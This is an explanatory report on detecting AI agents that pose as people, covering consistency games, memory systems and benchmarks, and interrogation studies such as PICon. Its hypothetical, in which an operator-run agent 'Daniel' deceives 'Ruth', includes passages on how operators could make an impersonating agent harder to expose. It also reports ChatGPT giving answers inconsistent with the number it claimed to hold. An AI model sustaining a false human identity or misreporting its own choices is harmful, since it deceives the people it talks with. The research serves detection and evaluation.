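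A year later, on 26 November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games of Bulls and Cows with ChatGPT's voice mode. Each time it said it had picked a number, but between the fourth and seventh guesses its answers became impossible to reconcile. A program chose every guess from the numbers that still fitted all the earlier answers. In one game only 73685 was left, but when the program guessed it, ChatGPT said just two digits were right. At the end of four games it named a number that conflicted with at least four of its own answers. In the other game, it said it had forgotten the number. The test covered one account, in Turkish, on one day, and a voice assistant has less time to reason than a text model.

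Whether a text model does better depends partly on whether its private reasoning is kept between turns. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes conversations in which the software discards the reasoning after each step, so a number chosen there would disappear. But some newer models can keep it. OpenAI offers developers a setting, listed for GPT-6, that carries earlier reasoning into later turns. Anthropic now keeps earlier reasoning by default for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, and several others.

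Keeping an agent's earlier reasoning only helps if the model wrote its choice there. The closest evidence comes from Baldelli and colleagues, whose agents kept all their earlier reasoning and passed 82–98% of the Hangman games. None of these studies tested GPT-6 or a current Claude model in this way. They show that agents without a private store fail, but not how often today's best text models fail.

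A model that never chose a fact can also use reasoning to invent one when asked. Huang and colleagues had models think of four numbers and then follow a card-trick routine of copying, moving and discarding them, which guarantees that the last number left matches one set aside earlier. DeepSeek-R1 reported matching numbers in all 150 trials and o3-mini in 96.7%, while GPT-4o, answering without step-by-step reasoning, did so in 2–3% at best. The models did not have to state a number until the end, so a reasoning model could invent four numbers then and work through the whole routine before replying.

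### Using the games to identify an agent

Huang and colleagues argue that the number game would expose a language model in a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. The judge would ask about each number, record the fraction of answers that are yes, and suspect a machine if the sum of these fractions is far from 1.

This test is hard to run because each conversation provides only one answer. The published figures took 2,000 conversations per model. Fewer would be enough to detect an agent that always says no. An honest person who picks a new number each time and hears a random guess from 1 to 10 says yes about one time in ten, so 30 noes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time. But the tester still needs 30 fresh conversations with the same speaker. A person would remember the earlier games and tire of them, and an account like Daniel's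 usually continues a single conversation.

Asking about all ten numbers in one conversation is quicker but makes the test much easier to pass. The agent's earlier answers are in the context window, so it only has to notice that it has denied nine numbers and must accept the tenth.

The longer games work within a single conversation, but they require strange questions. GPT-4o typically answered dozens of questions about volume and density before it contradicted itself. Bulls and Cows exposed ChatGPT's voice mode in at most seven guesses, though Kocakir and Ugurdag used a program to choose the guesses and check the answers. A judge in a Turing test has some license to ask odd questions, but Ruth would have trouble fitting such a game into an evening chat, and Daniel could decline to play.

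She could try something similar in small talk, for example by asking whether Daniel's dentist is a woman, whether the office is near the harbor and whether he has gone there since childhood. But a few loose answers like these rarely contradict each other.

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Kocakir and Ugurdag had people play their games either. A person can surely remember a number between 1 and 10 for a minute, but is much more likely to make mistakes when comparing the density of objects 250 times or scoring five-digit guesses by ear. A contradiction in those games is therefore weaker evidence of a machine than it first appears.

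Even perfectly consistent answers would not prove that the speaker had chosen anything. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that had no number but always gave an answer that fit at least one remaining number. Its games took 5.92 guesses on average, the same as those of a host with a real number, and nobody could tell the two apart from a transcript. They propose having software choose the number and publish a code computed from it before the first guess. The code doesn't reveal the number, but it lets the player check at the end that nobody changed it. This protects players of an open game but doesn't help detect an agent posing as a person.

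An operator can also easily fix the lack of a stored choice, either with a private note of the kind Baldelli and colleagues tested or by keeping the model's earlier reasoning where the provider allows it.

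## How much have longer contexts and memory systems fixed?

A private note can hold a secret number because the number never changes, but an agent that talks to the same person for months has to keep hundreds of facts, notice when one of them changes, and find the right one when it is needed. Developers have worked on this by enlarging the context window, so that more of the conversation fits inside it, and by building memory systems that keep notes outside it.

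### One fact in a memory system

In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the stages of a memory system separately, and their results show where a fact is likely to go missing. They generated 3,065 simulated histories between a user and an agent, totaling almost 51,000 sessions, and had people check which notes a correct memory should contain after each session. Then they had 20 language models build, update and search memories of their own.

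Suppose Ruth asks Daniel what to buy as a housewarming present for her brother Mark, who has just moved to Moncton. After the session, in a stage called capture, a language model reads the conversation and writes short notes, such as "Mark, Ruth's brother, lives in Moncton". The model may well skip that note, because Ruth mentioned the move only in passing. In Tao and colleagues' tests, about 54% of the notes that open-weight models wrote were correct, but they covered only 15% of what the models should have recorded. The four proprietary models did little better, at 61% and 18%. A typical memory held about 75 notes, compared with 324 in the version that people had checked. Many of the missing notes evidently didn't matter much, since Kimi-K3 captured only 19% of the material and still answered 75% of the later questions.

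In the spring, Ruth writes that Mark has taken a job in Toronto and moved again, so the software has to update its old note. *MINDSET* (Dutta, Tummala and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things it can do with new information: add it as support for an existing note, replace the note while keeping the old version as history, keep both because they apply in different circumstances, or start a separate note. Toronto should replace Moncton as Mark's home. But if Ruth writes that Mark stays in Moncton when he visits their mother, the software should keep both facts, because both are true. Models are bad at this decision. When Tao and colleagues gave them a correct set of existing notes, an average of 84% of the deletions proposed by open-weight models were wrong, compared with 78% for proprietary models.

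The software then stores the note, usually with an embedding so it can search by meaning. A true note can still mislead if it has lost its date or source. For example, "Mark has just moved" is wrong a year later. *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) describes a commercial system that avoids some of these problems by storing the original words with the speaker and date instead of a rewritten note.

When Ruth mentions a weekend in Toronto, the software retrieves the notes that best match her message. Luo and colleagues point out that old information often stays relevant in meaning after it has stopped being true, and that nothing marks it as out of date. The software may therefore return Moncton along with Toronto, or instead of it. Questions that need several notes are harder. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the leading models ranked a relevant note first for 85–89% of questions, but their top choices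 included less than 63% of the notes a question required, even though the memory they searched was correct.

The final stage, writing the answer, is the most reliable. When Tao and colleagues supplied the right notes, the 20 models answered between 78.7% and 96.3% of questions correctly. When the models had to capture, update and retrieve the notes themselves, the proprietary models averaged 57.4% and the open-weight models 47.7%. Those averages also depend on how readily a model answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro captured more than any other model but declined to answer 42% of the questions, all of which had answers, and scored 42.4%. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 12% and scored 70.4%.

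### Compaction and lossy summaries

Compaction creates similar risks. In the memory system from *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025), for example, a model adds important facts to a running list after each exchange. When the list passes 30,000 tokens, another model compresses it to a 15,000-token summary, and the list starts growing again. A fact from the first week has to survive every later compression. If each compression kept a given fact 90% of the time, the fact would have about a 35% chance of surviving ten.

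A summary can also keep the wrong information. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) gave models simple problems, such as adding up the cost of 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, which is $46. A false claim in the conversation that the pens came to $27 led the model to a total of $55. Kwon then replaced the conversation with a short summary and told the model where the mistake was, without giving the right answer. The model could redo the sum if the summary kept the prices and dropped the wrong total, but no model, however capable, could recover if the summary kept that total and dropped the prices.

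Half of the eight models then did worse with the bad summary than with no memory. They declined to answer when the memory was empty but confidently repeated $55 when given the summary. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both cases. But when the software required them to fill in an answer field, as software that calls other programs often does, they entered the wrong value from the summary 72–100% of the time. They never entered it when the memory was empty.

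Kwon's remedy is to tell the model that writes the summary to keep the inputs and drop whatever can be worked out from them. With this instruction, later corrections succeeded in 49–88% of cases when a weak model wrote the summary, and in all of them when a leading model did. The instruction works only when the inputs are short and easy to identify, which is often true of personal details. For example, if a summary gives the date of birth of Daniel's daughter instead of saying she is eleven, it will still be correct after her next birthday.

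### How context windows have grown

Context windows have grown enormously since the first large language models, according to figures from Tavakoli and colleagues and from *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026).

| Models | Year of release | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | 2019–2020 | 512–2,000 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 | 2024–2025 | 100,000–200,000 |
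| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2025 | over 1 million |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2025 | 10 million |

Context windows have since grown more slowly. Anthropic's current maximum of one million tokens is about what Google and OpenAI offered in 2025. Larger windows also take a lot of computing power to use. Tavakoli and colleagues left Llama 4 Scout out of their tests because it required too much.

A million tokens is still far more than small talk uses. An average Multi-Session Chat conversation had about 66 messages and 1,614 tokens, or about 24 tokens per message. If Ruth and Daniel exchange 100 messages an evening, their fortnight of chat would come to about 34,000 tokens at that rate, and a million-token window would hold more than a year of their messages. Daniel's operator could therefore do without a memory system and send the model the whole conversation each time, if the cost were acceptable.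 The model might still overlook or misread some of it.

### Scores at launch and now

The best evidence of progress comes from *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, October 2024), a set of 500 questions, each with its own simulated history of chats between a user and an assistant. Users usually mention the relevant facts in passing, as when someone asking for help with car insurance reveals having bought a car. Wu and colleagues hid these chats among unrelated ones. Some questions require a single fact, while others require combining several sessions, tracking a change or working out dates. Thirty are about something the user never mentioned, and the right response is to say so. In the standard version, LongMemEval-S, each history is about 115,000 tokens long.

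At launch, GPT-4o answered 60.6% of the questions correctly when it had the full history, and 64.0% when Wu and colleagues prompted it to take notes on the sessions before answering. With only the relevant sessions, it scored 87.0% without notes and 92.4% with them. The model could answer most of the questions, but it had trouble finding and using the right passages in the full history.

Wu and colleagues also tested two commercial assistants by hand in August 2024, using 97 questions and histories about a tenth as long. With GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 57.7% correctly and Coze, another chatbot with a memory feature, answered 33.0%. GPT-4o scored 91.8% when it read the full histories, so the memory features had lost information that the model could have used. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important notes as the chats continued, while Coze often failed to record facts that the user had mentioned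 indirectly.

Two years later, Yadav ran LongMemEval-S on local hardware with Qwen 3.8 27B, an open-weight model. Given the full history, it answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. The error rate for models given the full history had therefore fallen from 36–39% to about 7%, halving roughly every ten months. That estimate rests on only two measurements, and Yadav used a cleaned version of the questions and a newer judge, GPT-5.5 instead of GPT-4o. Nobody has checked whether the questions were in the model's training data.

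Not every model improved this quickly. In *Do Conversational Agents Need Explicit Memory?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an earlier Qwen model of similar size, from July 2025, up to 100,000 tokens of the same histories, and it scored only 22.2%. Histories over that limit lost their oldest sessions, but that cannot explain most of the gap. Yadav's model also reasoned at length before answering, which may have helped it pick out the right session.

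Vendors of memory systems report higher scores. ContextStream reports 96.8% for its own system, with Claude Opus 5.5 writing the answers. Mem0's *AI memory benchmarks* gives Mem0's score as 94.4%, but warns that no two systems in its comparison used the same model, judge and search settings. It also lists two scores for the company Zep on the same benchmark, 94.7% claimed by Zep and 75.1% measured by ByteRover, a rival. Yadav is also a vendor, but the 92.8% result does little to promote Yadav's product, MemStrata, because the model achieved it without MemStrata.

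LoCoMo, the other widely used benchmark, doesn't allow a similar estimate because its scoring method has changed. It consists of questions about long conversations between two people. Its original scores measured word overlap with a reference answer, but developers now usually ask a model judge whether the answer is right. Even current scores depend heavily on the grading. Yadav's system scored 78.25% when the judge saw only the reference answer, and 90.91% for the same answers when the judge could also read the conversation.

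### Why high scores mislead

LongMemEval-S can no longer test a memory system properly, because its histories fit inside a modern context window. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) makes this point with results from Mastra, a company that sells software for building agents. GPT-4o, whose window is only slightly longer than the histories, scored 60.20% with everything in context and 84.23% with Mastra's compressed notes. Yadav's newer model did no better with MemStrata, which gave it about 23,000 tokens of selected passages per question. It answered 463 of 500 questions correctly, against 464 with the full history. Search can therefore save money by cutting the text by almost four fifths with almost no loss of accuracy, but a high score on this test doesn't show that a product remembers better than a long window does.

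LoCoMo's conversations are shorter still, at about 10,000 tokens, and its answer key is unreliable. Penfield Labs' audit found the errors that Panda mentions, which affect 6.4% of the answers. One answer names the car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and a picture of a red sports car. Another gives the wrong day for "last Saturday". In 24 cases, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker, so a system that identifies the right speaker loses points. A perfect system could score only about 93.6%, and vendors' scores of over 90% are so close to this limit that small differences between them are not meaningful.

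The questions also demand little of a memory system. According to Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, 94% of LoCoMo's questions and 85% of LongMemEval's can be answered from at most two earlier sessions. *Beyond Recall* (2026) adds that every LongMemEval answer is a fact somebody stated outright, so the test doesn't show whether a system has understood the person. A friend of Ruth's would be expected to know that she worries about Mark even if she had never written it.

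### Memory systems compared with a plain search

Elaborate memory systems may not be better than searching the original conversation. Zhou and colleagues compared six of them with a plain search, which stores every message unchanged and retrieves the ones closest in meaning to the question. On LongMemEval-S, the best memory system answered 64.0% of questions correctly, and the best plain search answered 78.0%. On a second benchmark, the scores were 53.9% and 56.2%.

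The choice of search program mattered more than the design of the memory. Switching to a stronger embedding model raised a plain search's score from 63.2% to 78.0%. Developers who compared their system with the weaker search could have concluded that their notes helped, when a better search would have helped more.

Zhou and colleagues then tried eight search methods and eight limits on how much text the answering model received. Plain search remained the strongest overall. In one comparison by question type, the best memory system beat the best plain search on only one type in LongMemEval-S, the 30 questions with no answer in the history. Its 6.7-point lead there amounts to two questions. Memory systems also did better in some cases where the model could receive only a little text.

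To find out why the systems did poorly, Zhou and colleagues bypassed the search and checked whether the stored notes could support the right answers. Some systems had discarded the necessary information while writing their notes, while others had kept it but failed to find it. Building the notes could take hours for a single conversation, whereas a plain search needs only an index of the messages. Wu and colleagues had found a milder version of the same problem in 2024. Compressing conversations into separate facts about the user lost information and lowered accuracy overall, though it helped with questions that combined several sessions.

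These results don't show that memory systems are useless. They cover research systems, most of which used a fairly small model to write the notes and answers. MemStrata, which selects original passages, beat a plain keyword search by 38 questions out of 500 and a search by meaning by 12, though only the lead over keyword search was clear enough to rule out chance.

### Tests that are still hard

Longer histories bring back some of the old errors. Yadav ran the same 500 questions with histories of about 1.5 million tokens, more than the model could read at once, and gave the model about 1.6% of each. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 85.4%. Questions about a single fact from one session were unaffected, with 122 of 126 right with the shorter histories and 123 with the longer ones. Most of the losses were on questions that combine several sessions, where correct answers fell from 117 to 102 out of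 133, and on questions about dates and sequence, where they fell from 124 to 110 out of 133.

*Locomo-Plus* (2026) found a similar pattern when it lengthened conversations. Recall of simple facts held steady, recall of events declined gradually, and the ability to respect unstated implications fell sharply. For example, a user might mention adopting a rescue dog and later ask which pet food to buy. The question doesn't much resemble the earlier message, so a search can easily miss that message.

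Tavakoli and colleagues designed their benchmark, BEAM, to be too long for most context windows. It has 100 simulated conversations of between 100,000 and 10 million tokens, with 20 questions about each. BEAM scores models from 0 to 1 on ten abilities, including putting events in order and noticing when the user's statements conflict. Four models that read as much of the conversation as they could averaged 0.24–0.28 at 100,000 tokens and 0.10–0.13 at 10 million. They did worst on conflicting statements, never scoring above 0.06 at any length, with or without a memory system.

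Scores on BEAM have since risen sharply. In October 2025, models that searched million-token conversations for relevant passages scored 0.27–0.31. In October 2026, Yadav's model scored 0.71 on a sample of 300 questions with an ordinary search by meaning, and 0.74 with MemStrata. On questions about conflicting statements, scores rose from about 0.03 to 0.74 with the ordinary search and 0.79 with MemStrata. An agent that can notice contradictions between its partner's messages hundreds of thousands of tokens apart could presumably check its own messages too, if its software prompted it to.

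It is harder to say how quickly this happened, because the tests differed in more than their dates. The models tested in 2025, such as GPT-4.1 nano, were small or old even then and received only five passages per question, while Yadav's received up to 24,000 tokens. Yadav also used a different judge. Zhou and colleagues found that the benchmark's official grading instructions left out the question being graded, and corrected this before using a shorter version of the benchmark. Yadav used the official instructions unchanged.

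Memora, a benchmark introduced in *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), shows much less progress. It simulates ten professionals whose plans and preferences change over a week, a month or a quarter. A typical question about a quarter draws on 28 earlier sessions and requires the agent to account for 15 changes or deletions. The score, out of 100, falls when an answer includes information the user has since withdrawn. For example, an agent would lose points if it listed Ruth's current plans correctly but added one she had dropped.

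Dedicated memory systems did worse as the history grew. On questions that asked for stored facts, MemoryOS fell from 51.8 with a week of history to 25.1 with a quarter, and MemoBase fell from 43.6 to 15.2. Most of the memory systems also relied more on outdated facts with longer histories. Language models without memory systems relied on them less, but only because much of the history, including the outdated facts, no longer fitted in their context windows. Of the wrong recommendations examined by hand, 64% came from an outdated preference that the system had failed to drop.

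Newer models didn't do much better. Genies tested four more recent models, among them Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, on one of the ten personas. On stored facts from a full quarter, they scored between 13.0 and 25.2. They scored zero on almost every test that required combining many facts, such as working out how much of a budget remained after a series of expenses. Fable 5 scored about the same for a quarter as for a week, so length alone can't explain the low scores. The models seem to have trouble assembling a complete and current list from many sessions, but the evidence for this is only a few questions about one persona.

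*MemoryArena* (2026) tests whether an agent can use what it learned in one session to complete a task in another, such as planning a group trip in which later bookings depend on earlier ones. The leading memory methods of early 2026 had low success rates. In August, *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated part of the benchmark with a small agent, Qwen3-8B. On 270 travel-planning tasks, every memory method scored between 2.6% and 4.0%, even with partial credit. An agent this weak would probably fail many of these tasks even with perfect memory, so the scores are little evidence of how well the memory methods work.

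### What a conversation partner would still notice

An agent that forgets everything between sessions is now more a sign of a poor setup than of AI in general. Consumer assistants such as ChatGPT draw on past chats, and a plain search can recover most single facts. If Daniel asks Ruth in 2026 whether she has any siblings, two weeks after she told him about her brother Mark, his operator has probably not connected any memory. Operators who run many accounts cheaply may still leave memory out, but those who want to keep up a long deception have little reason to.

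The errors that remain are harder to see. If the software never recorded a fact, or wrongly deleted it, Daniel just doesn't mention Moncton. Ruth might think him a little inattentive, but she would only find out what he had missed by asking.

Outdated facts are more noticeable, at least to the person who supplied the update. Ruth would be surprised if Daniel asked how Mark was settling into Moncton a month after she told him about Toronto. Someone reading the transcript could notice too, but only if it contained both messages.

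An agent may also remember too precisely. Yadav examined 30 answers from the memory system Zep that matched the reference answers but that a judge had marked wrong after reading the conversation. The main point was right in 27, but 25 added a detail that the conversation didn't support, most often an exact date where the speaker had written only "last week" or "last year". If Ruth had written only that Mark moved last month, and Daniel later told her it was on 14 March, she might wonder where he got the date.

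Models in Yadav's tests correctly answered all 56 questions about something the assistant had written earlier, even with 1.5 million tokens of history. Software that stores both sides of a conversation should therefore help Daniel stick to the details he has invented, such as the summer in Lisbon. But some developers may store only one side. Zhou and colleagues found that, of the plain searches they tried, the one that indexed only the user's messages did best on average. If an operator copied that design, Daniel would remember Ruth's life much better than his own, and Ruth could expose him by asking again about his past.

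The type of information also matters. Tao and colleagues found that models captured users' preferences for the agent's behavior about twice as well as ordinary facts, and three times as well as events. An agent may therefore follow Ruth's preference for short messages but forget what happened on the evening she stated it.

Persistent memory can also make errors more consistent. An agent without it that makes up a birth year may give a different one next week, but a mistaken note in memory can reappear in every later conversation. Kwon found that when agents build new notes from old ones, a single error can spread to many of the new ones. An agent with a mistaken note would give Ruth the same wrong answer each time she asked. It would pass a test of retest consistency, and only someone who knew the right answer could detect the error.

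## Are people more consistent than AI agents?

People also forget what friends have told them and give two versions of the same story, so an agent's lapses mean little unless people have faced the same questioning. Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison with PICon, an automated interrogation they gave to 63 people and 80 persona agents.

### The interrogation

PICon uses GPT-5 to ask the questions, GPT-5.1 to pick out claims that a web search could check, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to score the transcript afterwards.

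PICon starts with no information about the speaker, so it opens with ten background questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes and living conditions. They cover such things as year of birth, children, education, religion and whether the family saved money in the past year. Forty chained questions follow, each built on earlier answers. The questioner is instructed to assume that the identity is invented, to demand proper names and to keep each question under about 15 words. Once it has an employer's name, it may ask for the speaker's job title, the manager's name, the floor, the view from the desk and the route to work. It never points out a contradiction, and it later returns to earlier claims in different words. If the speaker uses a phrase such as "my profile", it asks who prepared the background documents.

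PICon also checks claims against the web as it goes. If a speaker claims to have taught CS 161 at Berkeley, for example, the software searches for the course and asks the speaker to confirm that the result is the one they meant, so that a mistaken search result doesn't count against them. After the fifty questions, it asks the first ten again.

The scores come from counting the judge's labels. For internal consistency, the judge labels each answer on whether it gives a substantive reply and whether it contradicts anything the speaker said before.

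- **Cooperativeness:** S_coop = (1/T) Σₜ I(answer t is substantive)
- **Non-contradiction:** S_nc = 1 − (1/(T − t\*)) Σₜ I(answer t contradicts earlier answers), summing over the turns after t\*
- **Internal consistency:** IC = 2 · S_coop · S_nc / (S_coop + S_nc)

T is the number of questions, t\* is the turn of the first substantive answer, and I(…) is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The last formula is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs. If Daniel gave substantive answers to 40 of 50 questions, starting with the first, and contradicted himself twice, he would score 0.80 for cooperativeness, 0.96 for non-contradiction and 0.87 overall. If he dodged 40 of the 50 and never contradicted himself, he would score 0.33 overall.

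External consistency is the harmonic mean of c and p̄, EC = 2p̄c / (p̄ + c), where c is coverage, the share of turns that contain a checkable claim, and p̄ is the average share of confirmed claims that the web evidence does not refute. Retest consistency is the share of the ten background questions that the speaker answers with the same meaning the second time.

### The scores

Kim and colleagues tested ten personas from each of eight sources. The ten from Character.ai, a commercial service for chatting with characters, were real public figures. OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM, the latter by Abdulhai and colleagues, are models trained to play personas. The other five sources are sets of written personas, all of which ran on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In the table, 1 is the best possible score. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the agents answered the background questions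 again in a new conversation.

| Speakers | Non-contradiction | Cooperativeness | Internal | External | Retest | New session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.94 | – |
| Nemotron | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Human Simulacra | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Character.ai | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| DeepPersona | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
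| Descriptive Persona | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Twin-2K-500 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Consistent LLM | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| OpenCharacter | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.59 |

Kim and colleagues draw each group's internal, external and retest scores as a triangle and conclude that no persona agent yet matches a real person's all-round consistency, because people's triangle has the largest area. However, five of the eight agent groups contradicted themselves less often than people did. People's non-contradiction rate of 0.94 over 49 answers amounts to about three contradictions per person, against one or two for an agent in those five groups. Only Human Simulacra, Character.ai and OpenCharacter contradicted themselves more often than people.

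Some of these contradiction rates are misleadingly low, because a speaker who dodges a question has little chance to contradict anything. Dividing each group's rate by its share of substantive answers roughly corrects for this. People then contradict themselves in about 7% of their substantive answers, and the four best groups in 3–5%. Consistent LLM goes from slightly better than people to much worse, at about 20%, and Character.ai reaches 31%.

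The gap is small enough that the judge's mistakes matter. On 200 turns labeled by five human annotators, the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with each other (0.83 against 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). But all 200 turns came from agents, so nobody measured how often the judge misreads a real person. If its false alarm rate is anything like GPT-5's 8% in Lewis and colleagues' deliberately difficult test, many of the contradictions it attributed to people never happened. The safest reading is that a cooperative person and a well-built agent contradict themselves about equally rarely.

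### Evasion

Most agents did worse than people because they gave fewer substantive answers. OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM often gave irrelevant replies, while the Twin-2K-500 agents went off topic or refused to elaborate. People gave substantive answers 86% of the time, and no agent group did so more than 81% of the time.

A further experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests why. They took one persona from each group and spent the whole session on a single subject (current employment, field of work or education). Average internal consistency fell from 0.69 to between 0.59 and 0.64. Some agents answered less and less as the questions became more detailed. Others, such as the Character.ai persona, kept answering but contradicted themselves repeatedly, because they made up details that their profiles did not contain. The Twin-2K-500 persona scored 0.18 and 0.11 on the two subjects about work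 but 0.88 on education, which its profile presumably covered better. The Nemotron persona had a broader profile and scored at least 0.88 on every subject. Eight agents are too few to rank the groups, but the pattern makes sense because an agent questioned beyond its profile has to either invent details or avoid answering, and each lowers its score in a different way.

Survey-taking agents also fail to answer some questions that people answer. When Dgani and colleagues asked models whether a government should make up a shortfall in university funding by cutting teachers' salaries or raising tuition fees, Gemini 3.6 Flash discussed the dilemma instead of choosing in 90% of first attempts. The system built to impersonate survey respondents answered "I don't know" at least once for 84 of its 200 personas, while none of the 914 people did. Dgani and colleagues thought these replies would make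 detection trivial, so they asked Gemini again until it chose and removed "I don't know" from the impersonator's options. Their detection scores therefore understate how easy it would be to spot an agent without these changes. But an operator can remove the option just as easily, and outside a survey plenty of people avoid personal questions, so Ruth would have no reason to be suspicious if Daniel declined to name his manager.

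### Facts, repeated questions and new conversations

The external scores also reward speakers who make many claims. When checked against the web, people's rate of unrefuted claims was 0.95, but only 51% of their turns contained anything to check, since most of a person's memories are not online. Character.ai made so many claims that its combined score was higher than people's, 0.71 to 0.66, even though its rate of unrefuted claims was only 0.79. For anyone trying to expose a false identity, the refuted claims are more useful than the combined score. For example, one agent gave a website address for a business called East Town Heritage Tours, and the search showed that nobody had registered it.

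People scored 0.94 on repeated questions, which understates their consistency. They lost points mainly for replies such as "I already answered that", which the judge marked as inconsistent but an observer would probably take as a sign of a person. Twin-2K-500 and Descriptive Persona scored higher than people. Character.ai, OpenCharacter and Consistent LLM scored far lower, changing facts as basic as a birth year.

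When Kim and colleagues cleared the conversation and asked the background questions again, even the best group, DeepPersona, changed about one answer in twelve. The researchers then set the models to always choose the most probable next word and shuffled the questions. Most groups improved slightly, but Consistent LLM fell from 0.31 to 0.15 and OpenCharacter from 0.59 to 0.40, so question order alone can change an answer. These two groups had done better in a new session than when PICon repeated the questions at the end of the interrogation, which suggests that the long conversation had made them less consistent.

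No person took the new-session test. People would surely give the same year of birth twice, but they could easily change their answer about whether their family "just got by" last year. The result also applies mainly to agents without a memory system that saves their own replies.

### Who the 63 people were

Kim and colleagues recruited participants by snowball sampling, asking people to pass the invitation on to others they knew. They avoided paid survey platforms because some answers there might come from AI. Most participants were in their twenties to forties, and many were Korean. The interview was in English, so some were probably writing in a second language, which could produce apparent contradictions they would not have made in their first. The average scores barely changed as the sample grew from 20 to 63, which suggests the figures are a good estimate for this group but is little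 evidence about anyone outside it.

The participants also knew the structure of the questions beforehand, received $30 each and were told to answer sincerely. The human scores therefore describe willing people answering honestly as themselves. PICon has no figures for people with a cover story, whom an investigator might most want to tell apart from an agent.

Ten personas per group is also a small sample. When Kim and colleagues drew new samples from the larger pools, Descriptive Persona's internal consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.83 and its external consistency from 0.59 to 0.66, level with people. The poor scores of the two specially trained models don't prove that such training is harmful, because the written personas ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a newer and stronger model than the one behind Consistent LLM.

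### How well people repeat their own answers

A person can easily give consistent answers to ten questions about family and work asked twice within an hour or so, so surveys give a better idea of how much people normally vary. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had about a thousand Americans take the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on attitudes and behavior, twice, two weeks apart. On average, people matched their own earlier answers about 81% of the time. Agents built from two-hour interviews with the same people matched those people's answers about 69% of the time.

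The Twin-2K-500 personas come from a similar project, which questioned over 2,000 people in four rounds. The last round repeated 17 tasks from the earlier ones, mostly classic experiments on biases in judgment, to measure how consistently people answered (*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, 2026). Toubia, Gui and colleagues, who collected the data, reported consistency similar to that in the General Social Survey.

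Most of these questions concern opinions and choices, so a changed answer is not a contradiction. Someone may trust the press a little less than they did two weeks earlier, or may never have had a firm view. Ordinary people give a different answer to roughly one question in five when asked again, so a respondent who repeated every answer exactly would be unusual.

Agents can also be too coherent within a single questionnaire. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with digital twins, agents built to answer as particular individuals would, on scales measuring how much someone relies on numbers and on intuition. Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when answers to related questions agree more closely, was about the same for people and twins on the numbers scale (0.79 and 0.78). On the intuition scale, it was 0.75 for people and 0.87 for twins. The twins' scores also varied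 less from one respondent to the next, perhaps because all of them lean toward the underlying model's typical answer. Detecting this lower variation requires comparing many respondents.

### Consistency and lying

PICon's premise is that structured questioning exposes an invented identity. Psychologists who study lying have found this much less reliable than it sounds, at least for people. In experiments where people tell the truth or lie over several interviews, the liars' accounts are often about as consistent as the honest ones, and sometimes more so. Interviewers and members of the public still commonly treat a changing story as a sign of deceit.

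Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall explained this with their "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis. Liars try to remember what they said last time and repeat it, while honest people try to remember what happened, dropping some details and adding others each time. Someone who has been to Lisbon may mention the tram when asked on Monday and the heat when asked on Thursday, while someone who invented the trip mentions the tram both times.

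An agent with its earlier messages in view can repeat a story more exactly than a human liar can. It has the exact words of its previous account and no other memory of the events, so its second account of Lisbon will tend to match the first unless something prompts it to add more. A story whose details stay the same over several weeks might therefore be better evidence of an agent than a story that wavers, although a person who has told an anecdote many times may also repeat it word for word.

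Questions that the liar did not expect work better. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed the members of pairs who had eaten lunch together in a restaurant or only pretended to. The liars had prepared for the obvious questions, and their answers to those revealed little. When the interviewers asked about the restaurant's layout and had each person draw it, the liars agreed with each other less than the honest pairs did. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of the pairs from the drawings.

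PICon's chained questions expose agents with thin profiles by the same principle. But the restaurant experiment compared two people who could not consult each other, while an agent is a single speaker with a written record of everything it has made up. If an unexpected question forces it to invent an answer, it can repeat that answer later.

### Remembering too well

If agents keep the exact words of a conversation and people don't, accurate recall may be a sign of an AI agent. Drożdż and Heilbron found that large models follow objects through a short story better than hurried people do. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the simplest task, participants see a string of digits one at a time and repeat it. People managed 6.88 digits on average,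 and every model repeated strings of 20 without a mistake. In another, participants read statements such as "Alice lives in New York" and "Alice moved to Boston" and answer questions about who lives where. The models were nearly perfect at this and at the other eight tasks, which included recalling a story and finding routes on a map that was no longer on the screen.

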